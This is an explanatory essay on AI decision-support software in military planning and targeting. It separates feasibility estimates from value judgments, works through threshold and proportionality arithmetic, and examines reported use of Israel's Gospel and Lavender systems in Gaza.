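# AI decision-support systems in military command: who decides what is feasible and who decides what is justified

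## What AI decision-support systems do in a military headquarters

An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning or language models to give military commanders and their staffs analyses, predictions or recommendations, which people may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in satellite pictures, propose targets, match weapons to targets and draft plans. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds other uses in its opening observations to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. These include helping to decide whom to detain and for how long, helping to choose a strategy, and predicting what an adversary is about to do.

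People keep the formal authority to decide, but the software changes the information they use. Their decisions involve two kinds of question. Feasibility questions are about what can be done and what would follow, including the chances of success, the time, the resources and the expected losses. Value questions are about whether the result is worth the resources, losses and risk, and whether the act is lawful and right. The hope is that a staff with less data to sift will have more time for judgement. The ICRC worries that the person making the final decision will instead become a "rubber stamp".

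### The difference from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. It need not contain AI; landmines sometimes count as autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these weapons from decision-support systems by who makes the decision about a particular target. People decide in advance what types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, and the weapon applies those criteria to whatever its sensors detect. A decision-support system shows its output to a user, who decides about the particular building or person.

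The difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support software matters most when the system makes a mistake, such as identifying a civilian as a fighter. An autonomous weapon will attack the civilian unless something stops it, while decision-support software leads to harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it. The safeguards for the weapon are therefore limits on target type, area and running time, plus a way to stop it. Preventing harm from the software depends almost entirely on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

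Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category a system belongs to, whatever its hardware. For example, the American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator must decide to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the target by itself. The manual mode keeps a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves.

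The word "support" may also be misleading. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the term because the field uses it, but they point out that it assumes the software helps, while in many instances the software appears to diminish the human role. The term describes what a system is meant to do, and evidence is needed to show whether a given system does it.

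### From decision trees to language models

Armed forces have had decision-support software since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the early programs relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added specialist knowledge. A rule-based program always returns the same output for the same input. For example, it can calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed, and anyone who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. But nobody can write rules for everything a staff wants to know. Machine learning instead fits a statistical model to examples, so the system classifies an object as a missile because it resembles the things that people labelled as missiles in its training data. Such a model can handle far messier data, but its users find it harder to predict and explain. Large language models, which generate text,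 are the most recent addition.

A present-day system usually combines several techniques:

- Image recognition sorts what a sensor picks up into classes. A typical output is that a vehicle in a drone video is an enemy tank, with 85% confidence.
- Data fusion joins many sources into one picture. MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social-media posts. Palantir claims that it can also alert users when a condition they have set comes true.
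- Optimisation searches for the best allocation under constraints, for example which of four launchers should fire at which of nine targets, and in what order. Somebody has to tell the program what "best" means.
- Scoring gives each person or object a number and sorts by it, as Israel's Lavender reportedly does with individuals.
- Language models write briefings, summaries and draft plans. One American company, Scale AI, has advertised a chatbot called Defense Llama as a help in choosing the munition to destroy a given target.

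Wood and colleagues argue that because these systems vary so much, "AI" is too broad a category to criticise or regulate. They compare two intelligence tools to show that an objection to one may not apply to the other. Clearview AI's facial recognition, which the company has offered to Ukraine, uses some 10 billion images, many scraped from Russian social media, and the obvious worries are bias and false matches. Primer's software translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, so people's appearance hardly matters, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspect.

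For all these techniques, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Data about combat is also scarce, and enemies try to corrupt it. A commander has much better grounds for trusting a machine to predict how far a shell will fly than whether a garrison will surrender, though both are questions of feasibility.

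The most widely established system in 2026 is probably Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memorandum making it a program of record, which brings stable funding, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The memorandum set the end of the fiscal year as the deadline for the transition, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) calls ambitious. NATO bought an AI-enabled warfighting system in 2025. The US Army has received two of Palantir's Titan trucks, mobile ground stations that run targeting software without a cloud connection. Israel has Lavender to identify people as targets and Gospel to identify buildings and other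 structures. Outsiders know these systems mainly through vendors' marketing and journalists' interviews, and Wood and colleagues admit that part of their account is inference.

### Planning an operation

Headquarters use AI decision-support systems in two processes, planning and targeting. NATO's standard account of planning, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), describes a dialogue between a commander and a planning group drawn from the staff.

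Planning begins with mission analysis. The planners study what the higher commander wants, what limits apply and which facts will shape the operation. NATO gives the example of a seaport that lacks the capacity to take heavy forces quickly. Engineers or other enabling troops may have to go first to enlarge it, and the plan needs an alternative port. Intelligence staff work out the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. The commander takes part in person, validates the results, and sets the criteria for the eventual choice of plan.

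The planners then draft several courses of action. A course of action is one candidate plan for reaching an objective. Each must pass five tests:

1. Feasibility: is it possible with the time, space and resources likely to be available?
2. Acceptability: are the likely gains worth the expected costs, including casualties and collateral effects?
3. Completeness: does it say who, what, when, where and why, and follow doctrine?
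4. Exclusivity: does it differ enough from the other options?
5. Suitability: does it accomplish the mission and comply with the commander's guidance?

Staff officers must repair or drop any draft that fails a test, and a dropped plan never reaches the commander. They therefore give a first answer to the value question before the commander sees a list. The commander reviews the remaining plans and may remove some, add others or change the criteria.

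Specialists then work out which troops each plan needs and how soon they could arrive. If time allows, the staff wargames every plan against the adversary's likely and dangerous moves, in cycles of action, reaction and counter-action. NATO treats the results as data points about risk and opportunity that neither validate nor invalidate a plan.

The staff then compares the plans, using the same criteria and weights for each. The comparison may use free text, ratings (such as good, medium and bad), numbers or a ranking, as the commander prefers. The staff recommends the plan most likely to succeed among those with acceptable costs and a level of risk the commander is willing to take. The commander may accept that plan, alter it, merge it with another or order a new one, and should explain the choice, including the risks accepted. The next commander up must still approve the resulting concept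 of operations.

A machine could contribute to every one of these steps, and time pressure makes that attractive. When headquarters plan one after another, each should use no more than a third of the available time to reach its commander's decision, because the units below need the rest. NATO's doctrine on AI is still tentative. Under an annex on future planning, information planners should consider the degree and focus of AI in decision-making.

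### Choosing and striking a target

Targeting means choosing people or objects to act against and deciding how. American joint doctrine has a six-step targeting cycle, which the Eunomia Journal outlines. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* mirrors this cycle for battalions and larger units. The steps often overlap or run backwards. The table shows the usual division of work, and its last column draws largely on Blanchard and Bruun.

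| Step | Who does the work | Who holds authority | What software can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state and objectives | Commander and planners | Commander, within political direction | Little so far; wargames may have an indirect influence |
| Target development and prioritisation | Intelligence analysts find, identify, vet and nominate targets | Commander or delegate approves the target list | Detections, scores, nominated targets |
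| Capabilities analysis | Targeting specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm | None exercised yet: the product is an estimate | Weapon suggestions, collateral damage estimates |
| Decision and force assignment | Staff present the case; the legal adviser comments | Commander or delegate | Available units and suitable weapons |
| Mission planning and execution | The assigned unit | Unit commander, within orders | Tracking and updated locations |
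| Assessment | Analysts judge the damage | Commander decides whether to strike again | Damage detection, draft reports |

Large headquarters put committees between the analysts and the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) gives roles to a joint targeting coordination board, a joint fires element and a targeting working group.

ISMLLW's *Targeting* (2018), a slide presentation from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, includes an example of the sheet such a board receives. The target is a headquarters, the weapon is a Mk-82 bomb, and the desired effect is to "neutralize". The stated purpose is to weaken a force's ability to attack civilians in Tripoli. The collateral damage level is 5, which calls for a casualty estimate. The sheet lists two figures next to the level, 250 marked D and 12 marked N, presumably for day and night, and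 allows an attack only at night. Software could produce both figures and suggest the bomb. Whether damaging that headquarters justifies twelve casualties would remain a value question even with a larger model.

The legal adviser tells the commander what the law permits but doesn't normally approve the strike. System operators and the vendor's engineers have no formal say over any target but still affect the result. Operators run the searches and choose the filters. Engineers build and update the models, and Blanchard and Bruun note that design and development can already settle targeting matters such as which general types of target a system looks for. To give commanders more control over this, CSET recommends that they set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a system, that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units appoint an officer to record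 the software's flaws and the users' mistakes.

### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

Three rules govern every attack, whatever software a headquarters uses. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on feasible precautions requires attackers to take the steps practicable in the circumstances to verify targets and spare civilians. The ICRC holds that these duties bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that these people cannot transfer them to a program. Commanders may use computer analysis, and a well-designed system may help them meet their duty to assess the information available from all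 sources. But in the ICRC's view, a commander who concludes from one system's output alone that an object is a lawful target has probably not met that duty.

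## Separating what can be done from what is worth doing

### What planners already separate

The five tests that NATO planners apply to a draft plan have close counterparts in American joint doctrine. It requires a course of action to be adequate, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. "Adequate" corresponds to NATO's "suitability" and "distinguishable" to its "exclusivity". In both lists, feasibility and acceptability are separate tests.

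A plan can pass either of these tests and fail the other. A night assault that would almost certainly take a hill but lose half a battalion is feasible, though for most hills it would be unacceptable. Everyone would accept a plan to free every hostage without firing a shot, but it is probably impossible. Better information about roads, fuel and enemy strength can in principle settle an argument about feasibility, but two officers who agree on all of those facts may still disagree about whether the hill is worth losing half a battalion.

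Planning terms separate estimates from value judgments less clearly than the tests do. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, which condenses the American manual on joint planning, treats risk as the probability and consequence of harm to something valued. The probability is an estimate, but "valued" means that somebody has decided what counts as a loss. A staff officer who tells the commander that the risk is "moderate" combines the two, so the commander can't tell whether the harm is unlikely or merely unimportant to the person who wrote the briefing.

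Whether a plan is feasible can depend on an earlier choice that planners don't see. Suppose an air component can fly forty sorties a day and its commander has given six of them to one operation. A plan for that operation that needs eight counts as infeasible, even though the aircraft exist. Planning software that is given six sorties as a limit will reject the plan, and its users may never learn that the commander would have released two more for a good enough reason.

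The political scientist Herbert Simon drew a general version of this distinction in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), arguing that every decision rests on two kinds of premise. Factual premises are claims about the world that evidence could show to be true or false. Value premises are claims about what ought to happen, which no observation can prove. Simon illustrates the difference with a passage on surprise from an infantry handbook. Whether surprise helps attacks succeed is a factual question, but the instruction to attack is a value premise that cannot be derived from facts about surprise.

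Simon also noticed that most goals inside an organisation are means to some further goal. Engineers ordered to block a road treat the block as their goal and don't need to judge whether it is worthwhile. The brigade that gave the order wants the block to protect a flank, and whether it will do so is a question of fact. The same goal can therefore be a value premise at one level of command and a factual premise one level up. When a planning program is given a goal, somebody at a higher level should still be able to ask whether reaching it would do any good.

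### Cheaper prediction and the price of judgement

The best-known argument for giving the factual part to machines comes from economics. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former naval intelligence officer, argue that machine learning lowers the cost of statistical prediction and so raises the value of good data and clear judgement, which prediction needs to be useful. They treat data and judgement as economic complements to prediction, in the same way that butter is a complement to bread and people buy more of it when bread gets cheaper.

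In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, which includes recognising a vehicle in a picture as well as forecasting. Judgement means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each result would be. In a military setting, this includes specifying an operation's objectives and limits, such as rules of engagement. If a machine makes a thousand predictions where a staff once made ten, somebody has to decide whether each of the thousand is worth acting on.

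They expect the benefit of automation to depend on how much relevant data exists and on how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Automation does well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Judgement difficult | People work with machines (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

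The upper right cell is the most worrying for anyone who runs a targeting system. The goal is clear, so software can pursue it without human input, but the data are too poor to determine reliably when the goal applies. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops because of false positives.

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, turn a similar idea into a procedure. All three were serving US Air Force officers, and they borrow the sequence of rational choice theory. Their example is a pilot hunting a surface-to-air missile battery:

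1. She lists her alternatives: attack from long range, or go in close.
2. She lists the results each could have: she destroys the battery or fails to, and she survives or does not.
3. She estimates the probability of each result, given each alternative.
4. She decides how much she values each result, which means putting the mission, her own life and the lives of others on one scale.

The best alternative is then the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. DeWees and colleagues would assign the first three steps to algorithms, with occasional human input, and the fourth only to people. They have good reason to let algorithms handle the probabilities, since most people combine even two conditional probabilities badly.

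The fourth step is demanding. In their illustration, a commander gives 1,000 points to the destruction of an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to the loss of a fighter. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier at no loss and sinking two while losing two fighters, because both come to 1,000. If she isn't, the points are wrong and she has to change them. This exercise would make many commanders think harder about their priorities than they do now. But fixed points assume that losing the twentieth fighter is as bad as losing the first, and a commander with two fighters left would disagree. Preferences depend on the situation, so they are hard to write down before it arises.

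### How sure is sure enough

The split described so far depends on people being able to finish the factual work before they take up values. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied that they can in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

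In targeting, the hypothesis might be that a vehicle in a drone video is a missile launcher. Let p be the probability that it is one. Let Cw be the cost of a wrongful strike, on a vehicle that is something else, and let Cm be the cost of missing a real launcher by holding fire. Correct decisions cost nothing on this scale. Striking goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Holding fire goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × Cm. Striking is the better choice when

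(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm,

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm).

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, state the same condition in terms of payoffs. A safe action pays S, and a risky one pays R if the prediction is right and r if it is wrong. Someone with confidence a in the prediction should take the risky action if aR + (1 − a)r > S. Setting Cw = S − r and Cm = R − S gives the rule above.

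Suppose the software gives p = 0.93. A commander who thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher has a threshold of 9/10, or 0.90, and should strike. Another commander with the same picture and software who thinks it is nineteen times as bad has a threshold of 19/20, or 0.95, and should hold fire. About seven in a hundred such identifications would be wrong. Striking all hundred would be as bad as missing 63 launchers by the first commander's ratio and 133 by the second's, while holding fire every time would miss about 93.

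An auditor can also run the calculation backwards, because a threshold of t implies that the unit treats a wrongful strike as t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed target. If it strikes whenever the score exceeds 0.80, it is treating a wrongful strike as four times as bad, whether or not anybody said so. At 0.99, the figure is 99 times. An engineer may have chosen 0.80 only to limit false alerts, each of which takes up a few seconds of an analyst's time, but the threshold becomes a judgement about lives when the unit starts treating every alert as a target.

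The formula shows that no threshold is purely technical, but there are good reasons not to treat it as permission to fire. It deals only with identity, so a vehicle that passes may still be parked beside a hospital. The score also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 93 in every 100 objects with a score of 0.93 really are launchers; if the true figure is 88, both commanders should hold fire. And many people would refuse to weigh an innocent death against a missed launcher at all. The law partly supports them, because it requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, no matter how many targets they lose as a result.

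An AI system might avoid this judgment by reporting only a probability. Richard Jeffrey made roughly this argument in his 1956 reply to Rudner, saying that scientists can assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave acceptance to those who must act. A screen that shows "launcher, 0.93" does leave the commander more to decide than one that draws a red box around the vehicle. But Rudner had anticipated this argument and answered that anyone who reports 0.93 has already accepted the claim that 0.93 is the right figure.

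Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's side in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at earlier stages of research. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours errs towards protecting the public, while counting them as healthy tissue errs towards sparing industry needless regulation. People who label training images face a similar choice over a pickup truck with a tarpaulin across its bed. If their instructions tell them to label doubtful vehicles as military, the trained model will give such trucks higher scores. A commander who later sets a cautious threshold will be applying it to scores that the labelling instructions have already shifted. Testing the scores against vehicles whose identity investigators later established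 would reveal the shift, but such checks are hard to do in war.

### The second meaning of "feasible"

A commander can usually look again before choosing whether to strike or hold fire. Suppose another drone pass would identify the vehicle, but there is a 30% chance that it drives away first. The expected loss from looking again is then 0.93 × 0.30, or about 0.28 of a missed launcher. For the commander with the 9:1 ratio, striking at once has an expected loss of 0.07 × 9, or 0.63. Under the threshold rule, she should strike rather than hold fire, but looking again is better than either. It is better by a wider margin for the commander with the 19:1 ratio, whose best choice so far was to hold fire, with an expected loss of 0.93.

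The legal rule on feasible precautions involves a similar comparison. Additional Protocol I of 1977, one of the main treaties on the conduct of war, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. Many states understand "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

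"Feasible" means different things in planning and in law. For a planner, a second drone pass is feasible if the unit has a drone, fuel and a clear sky. In law, the answer also depends on whether the added safety for civilians justifies the delay, the danger to the crew and the chance of losing the target. The legal question has both a factual part and a value part, so a staff can go wrong by treating the planning answer as the legal one. If the schedule leaves four minutes between detection and strike, a planner may truthfully report that there is no time for a second pass, but the legal adviser still has to ask why the schedule leaves four minutes.

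Better tools may also raise the standard of care an attacker must meet. An artillery unit with only a grid reference can do little to verify a target, but one with a drone overhead and software that can search a week of video for signs of children can do much more, so it has a weaker excuse for not checking. If software cuts a two-hour analysis to five minutes, lack of time no longer excuses skipping it. How far this duty extends is open to dispute. Armed forces resist the idea that owning an advanced sensor obliges them to use it in every attack, since they may need it more urgently elsewhere, and a strict reading would put heavier duties on whichever side had invested more in care. The definition of feasible allows for that defence, because military considerations are among the circumstances it covers, but it does not allow a unit to ignore a capable tool that is sitting idle. A headquarters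 that buys software to save time may therefore be legally required to use some of that time for further checks.

### A worked example: the bridge

In a hypothetical case, an enemy brigade is moving towards a river, and a commander is considering whether to destroy the bridge it will use. The commander's reserve is on its way to defend the near bank. The planning software estimates an 80% chance that the strike will succeed, a delay of 12 to 18 hours if it does, and 6 civilian deaths (range 0 to 25).

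| Input | Kind | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of success | Feasibility | Weapon accuracy and the strength of the structure; someone must define "success" |
| 12 to 18 hours of delay | Feasibility | The enemy's bridging equipment, and what the enemy chooses to do |
| 6 expected civilian deaths | Mixed | An estimate, made after someone decided which deaths to count |
| Range of 0 to 25 | Mixed | An estimate, made after someone decided how unlikely a bad result may be before the range leaves it out |
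| Waiting until night | Mixed | How many people cross at night, and how much delay is worth accepting for their sake |
| What the delay is worth | Value | The purpose of the wider operation |
| Whether the deaths are excessive | Value | The proportionality rule |

The 80% deserves more trust than the delay of 12 to 18 hours, because physics and engineering support the 80%, while the delay depends on people. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have adequately validated few combat models that go beyond physics. It adds that some uncertainty will remain however much data is collected. After enough tosses, one can know that a coin is fair and still not know how it will land next, and guessing an enemy's next move is often like guessing an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. An accurate display would mark the delay as much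 less certain than the 80%.

If a successful strike causes an average delay of 15 hours and a failed strike causes none, the expected delay is 0.80 × 15, or 12 hours. With six expected deaths, that is one death for every two hours of delay. This is a ratio of two estimates, and it gives no information about whether the delay would justify the deaths.

The value of delaying the enemy depends on how much more time the reserve needs to reach the river. If it needs 10 more hours than it has now, any successful strike gives it enough time. If it needs 24, no successful strike does, and the deaths would achieve almost nothing. If it needs 16, and every delay between 12 and 18 hours is equally likely, a successful strike holds the enemy long enough in one case out of three. The chance of achieving what the commander wants is then 0.80 × 1/3, or about 27%. The software's 80% was an accurate estimate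 of the chance that the bridge would fall. As in Simon's chain of means and ends, the targeting staff's goal is a means for the commander, and it may not achieve the commander's end.

The figure of 6 deserves the same suspicion, because it might describe a bridge that a few people cross at all hours or one that is usually empty but crowded on market days. A commander might accept a strike on the first and refuse one on the second, though the average is the same. Somebody chose to print the average in large type and the 25 in brackets, and by Rudner's reasoning that was partly a judgement about which error matters more. Somebody also chose what to count. If the bridge is the only road to a hospital, destroying it may lead to deaths on the far bank a week later, which a program that models blast and fragments will not include.

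The commander could also wait. Suppose a strike at two in the morning would cut the expected deaths from 6 to 1, but there is a 25% chance that the brigade's lead battalion will have crossed by then, which lowers the chance of destroying the bridge in time from 80% to 60%. Software can supply each of those numbers. The commander has to decide whether five fewer expected deaths justify the lower chance of success, and the law will hold him or her to the standard of a reasonable commander.

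An input contains a factual question if two people who cared about exactly the same things could still disagree about it, and a value question if two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree. When an input contains both, the staff should separate them before the commander sees it.

Some scholars doubt that anyone can keep questions of fact and value separate in practice. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will blur into a continuum. The OODA loop is the military theorist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which orientation, meaning a person's experience, culture and expectations, shapes what that person notices. *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) similarly argues that current command systems redistribute thinking across a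 network of people and machines, which is a larger change than speeding up the old process. Both are probably right about headquarters. A commander who reads "80%" before asking what the delay is for has already started to think about the bridge as a technical problem. This is a reason not to assume that software will handle the facts, people will handle the values, and the handover between them will need no attention. But predicting 6 deaths is still different from judging how much those deaths matter, and a staff that knows the two tend to get mixed up has more reason to write them down separately.

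### Three things that could happen

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that prediction makes judgement more valuable in the economic sense, meaning that good judgement would improve the result by more than it used to. This does not mean that anyone will exercise it.

The economic model behind their argument supports a more qualified conclusion. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, people can discover a hidden opportunity that makes a risky action more attractive or a hidden drawback that makes it less so. Without good predictions, a cautious person defaults to the safe action, and only a hidden opportunity can change that decision. When good predictions are available and the machine predicts favourable conditions, the default becomes the risky action, and only a hidden drawback can change it. Better prediction therefore makes noticing drawbacks more valuable and noticing opportunities less valuable.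 For a headquarters where software nominates targets all day, this suggests prizing officers who spot reasons not to strike.

If people are equally good at noticing both, better prediction and human judgement are complements in the model only when S − r > 2(R − S), meaning that a wrongful strike is more than twice as bad as a missed target. Both commanders in the launcher example easily meet that condition. For a commander who thought the two errors about equally bad, better software would reduce the value of judgement. So the claim that AI makes human judgement more important in war rests partly on a value premise, though most people who accept the law of armed conflict would share it.

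The model also accounts for limited attention. A person with formal authority over many decisions judges each one less well as the number grows, so they knowingly and sensibly focus on the decisions where judgement matters most and let the machine's prediction determine the rest. Agrawal and colleagues describe the machine as having "real authority" over those remaining decisions, even though the person would have made some of them better. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) presents a companion model in which prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, and in war it is often very difficult.

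Lindsay has kept to his position as military use of AI has grown. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), which develops his argument, acknowledges that war often lacks the stable institutions within which commercial AI succeeds. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), he cites a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly because of AI, and argues that such systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. That may well be true, but it leaves open what the organisations do with the time they save. There are three possibilities, and the bridge can illustrate each.

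Decision-support software may give commanders more time to consider whether a plan is justified. If the software works out the blast, the routes and the repair times in minutes, the commander can spend the hour saved on whether the reserve really needs 16 hours and what the town will do without a bridge. A headquarters that uses the time this way will reject some feasible plans and record why they were not worth carrying out.

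The staff may instead spend the hour checking the machine's work, such as whether 80% should be 75% and whether the pictures are recent. These checks are useful, and everyone can truthfully report that people reviewed the plan. But if the staff never ask the value questions, their notes will record corrected estimates and nothing about whether the delay justifies six deaths.

Somebody may instead have answered the value questions beforehand, in the system's settings. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that when people can specify a judgement in advance, it can govern many cases, which tempts organisations to concentrate decisions at the top. DeWees and colleagues welcome this because it lets machines act at full speed on values that a commander has chosen. Suppose a senior officer has set a ceiling of ten expected deaths for any strike on a bridge. A strike expected to kill six people would then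 go ahead. A rule that a named person wrote calmly and with legal advice may well be better than the judgement of an exhausted major, but the person who wrote it was thinking about bridges in general and knew nothing about the particular bridge being targeted.

An inspector could tell these headquarters apart by changing a fact that affects only the strike's value. If the reserve has already reached the river, for example, the delay no longer matters, and a commander who is asking whether the strike is worth carrying out will call it off. Staff who only check estimates will find that the 80% is still correct, and six deaths will still be under a ceiling of ten.

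## Setting objectives, limits and thresholds before the system runs

The ceiling of ten expected deaths in the bridge example is a preset limit, a number or rule that someone fixes before a system runs and that settles a trade-off. Decision-support software needs several such settings before it can recommend anything, and each reflects a judgement about what matters.

### Who controls the settings

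Armed forces differ in how they divide this work and publish little about it. The usual pattern is roughly this:

| Setting | Who normally sets it | Who may change it | Can the approving officer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an optimiser maximises | Engineers, from the buyer's or planning staff's specification | Engineers; sometimes planners who can adjust weights | Seldom; the officer sees ranked options |
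| Which categories count as targets | Political leaders and senior commanders, with legal advice; engineers turn the categories into labels | The same leaders; in effect also engineers, by relabelling or retraining | The category's name, but rarely the label's definition |
| Confidence threshold | Engineers or a unit's data specialists | Often the operators who run searches | Sometimes the score, less often the cut-off |
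| Ceiling on expected civilian deaths | A senior commander or political leader, in orders or rules of engagement | That person or a higher authority | Usually, because it limits the officer's own authority |
| No-strike list | Intelligence staff at a high headquarters, with lawyers | A designated senior authority | Usually, as a list or a map layer |

Ceilings and no-strike lists were written orders before headquarters had this kind of software, so an approving officer can normally look them up. Objectives and thresholds began as engineering choices, so the officer may have to ask the vendor what they are.

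Suppose a program ranks two plans for allocating artillery. Plan A would destroy eight targets and kill ten civilians, while plan B would destroy six targets and kill two civilians. The program adds one point for each target and subtracts w points for each expected civilian death, so plan A scores 8 − 10w and plan B scores 6 − 2w. Plan A ranks first if w is below 0.25, and plan B ranks first if w is above it. An engineer who sets w at 0.2 has decided that one target is worth up to five civilian deaths, and one who leaves civilians out of the formula has set w at zero. In both cases, the officer sees only that the program ranks plan A first.

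If the program maximises targets destroyed under a ceiling of ten expected deaths, it rejects any plan above the ceiling and ranks the rest only by targets destroyed. It therefore ranks a plan that destroys eight targets with ten expected deaths above one that destroys seven with none.

Several groups of people shape the categories a system uses. Leaders decide whether forces may attack only an armed group's commanders or all its fighters, lawyers advise on who counts as a fighter, and engineers choose examples to train the model. An officer who reads "fighter" on a screen can't tell from the word whether the training examples included police officers or people who left the group years ago.

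No-strike lists are the easiest setting to audit because they name places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals and schools, and involve no trade-offs. But they depend on good data, and a clinic that opened in a basement last week is probably missing. Somebody must also decide when enemy use of a listed building ends its protection.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose software scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are combatants. With a strict threshold, it finds 60% of the combatants and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. With a loose one, it finds 90% and wrongly flags 1%.

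| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants found | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Combatants missed | 800 | 200 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 98 | 980 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | about 7.5% | about 35% |
| Share of all 100,000 classified correctly | 99.1% | 98.8% |

An engineer could truthfully report that the loose setting raises detection from 60% to 90% while overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. A commander who hears only this may not realise that a third of the people on the new list are not combatants. Overall accuracy barely changes because most of the 100,000 people are civilians whom the software correctly ignores at either setting.

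Switching to the loose setting adds 600 combatants and 882 other people to the list, so about 60% of the additional names are wrong. If the unit strikes everyone on the list, the switch makes sense only to someone who thinks that missing a combatant is at least about one and a half times as bad as striking the wrong person.

The two commanders from the launcher example would reject the loose setting. The first thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target. For her, the strict list does as much harm as 1,682 missed targets (98 × 9 + 800), and the loose one as much as 9,020. Using no list would miss all 2,000 combatants, so the strict list is the best of the three options. For the second commander, whose ratio is nineteen to one, the strict list does as much harm as 2,662 missed targets, so he should prefer no list. The software can't settle this disagreement, because both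 commanders accept every figure in the table.

A threshold that works in one place can also fail in another. If only 500 of the 100,000 people are combatants, the strict setting finds 300 and wrongly flags about 100, so a quarter of its list is wrong, compared with 69% for the loose setting. The share of wrong flags can also rise within a single war as combatants die or flee, even if the software stays the same.

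### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The main public debate about such settings concerns Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military used Gospel to nominate buildings as targets and Lavender to rate people for suspected affiliation with armed groups, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The fullest accounts of both systems are Yuval Abraham's reports for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald. Both rely largely on interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous.

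The Israeli military built these tools to produce more targets. RUSI, a British defence research institute, explains that in earlier conflicts the air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks. In 2019 Israel therefore announced a directorate to build up a stock of targets in advance. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day.

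Lavender reportedly scores Gaza's inhabitants from 1 to 100. The Washington Post's sources said a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changed addresses and phone numbers, or were named in Hamas files. Bombing makes many civilians change addresses too, so such scores may become less reliable when a military most wants to use them. One of +972's sources said the number of suspects kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

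The army had also widened the category of people it would attack in their homes. +972's sources told Abraham that the army previously had to carry out laborious checks to confirm that a human target was a senior operative. Early in this war, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary of his reporting, intelligence personnel checked only samples of Lavender's list. After two weeks they had found 90% of the sample correct and stopped checking, and from then on the army treated the list as an order.

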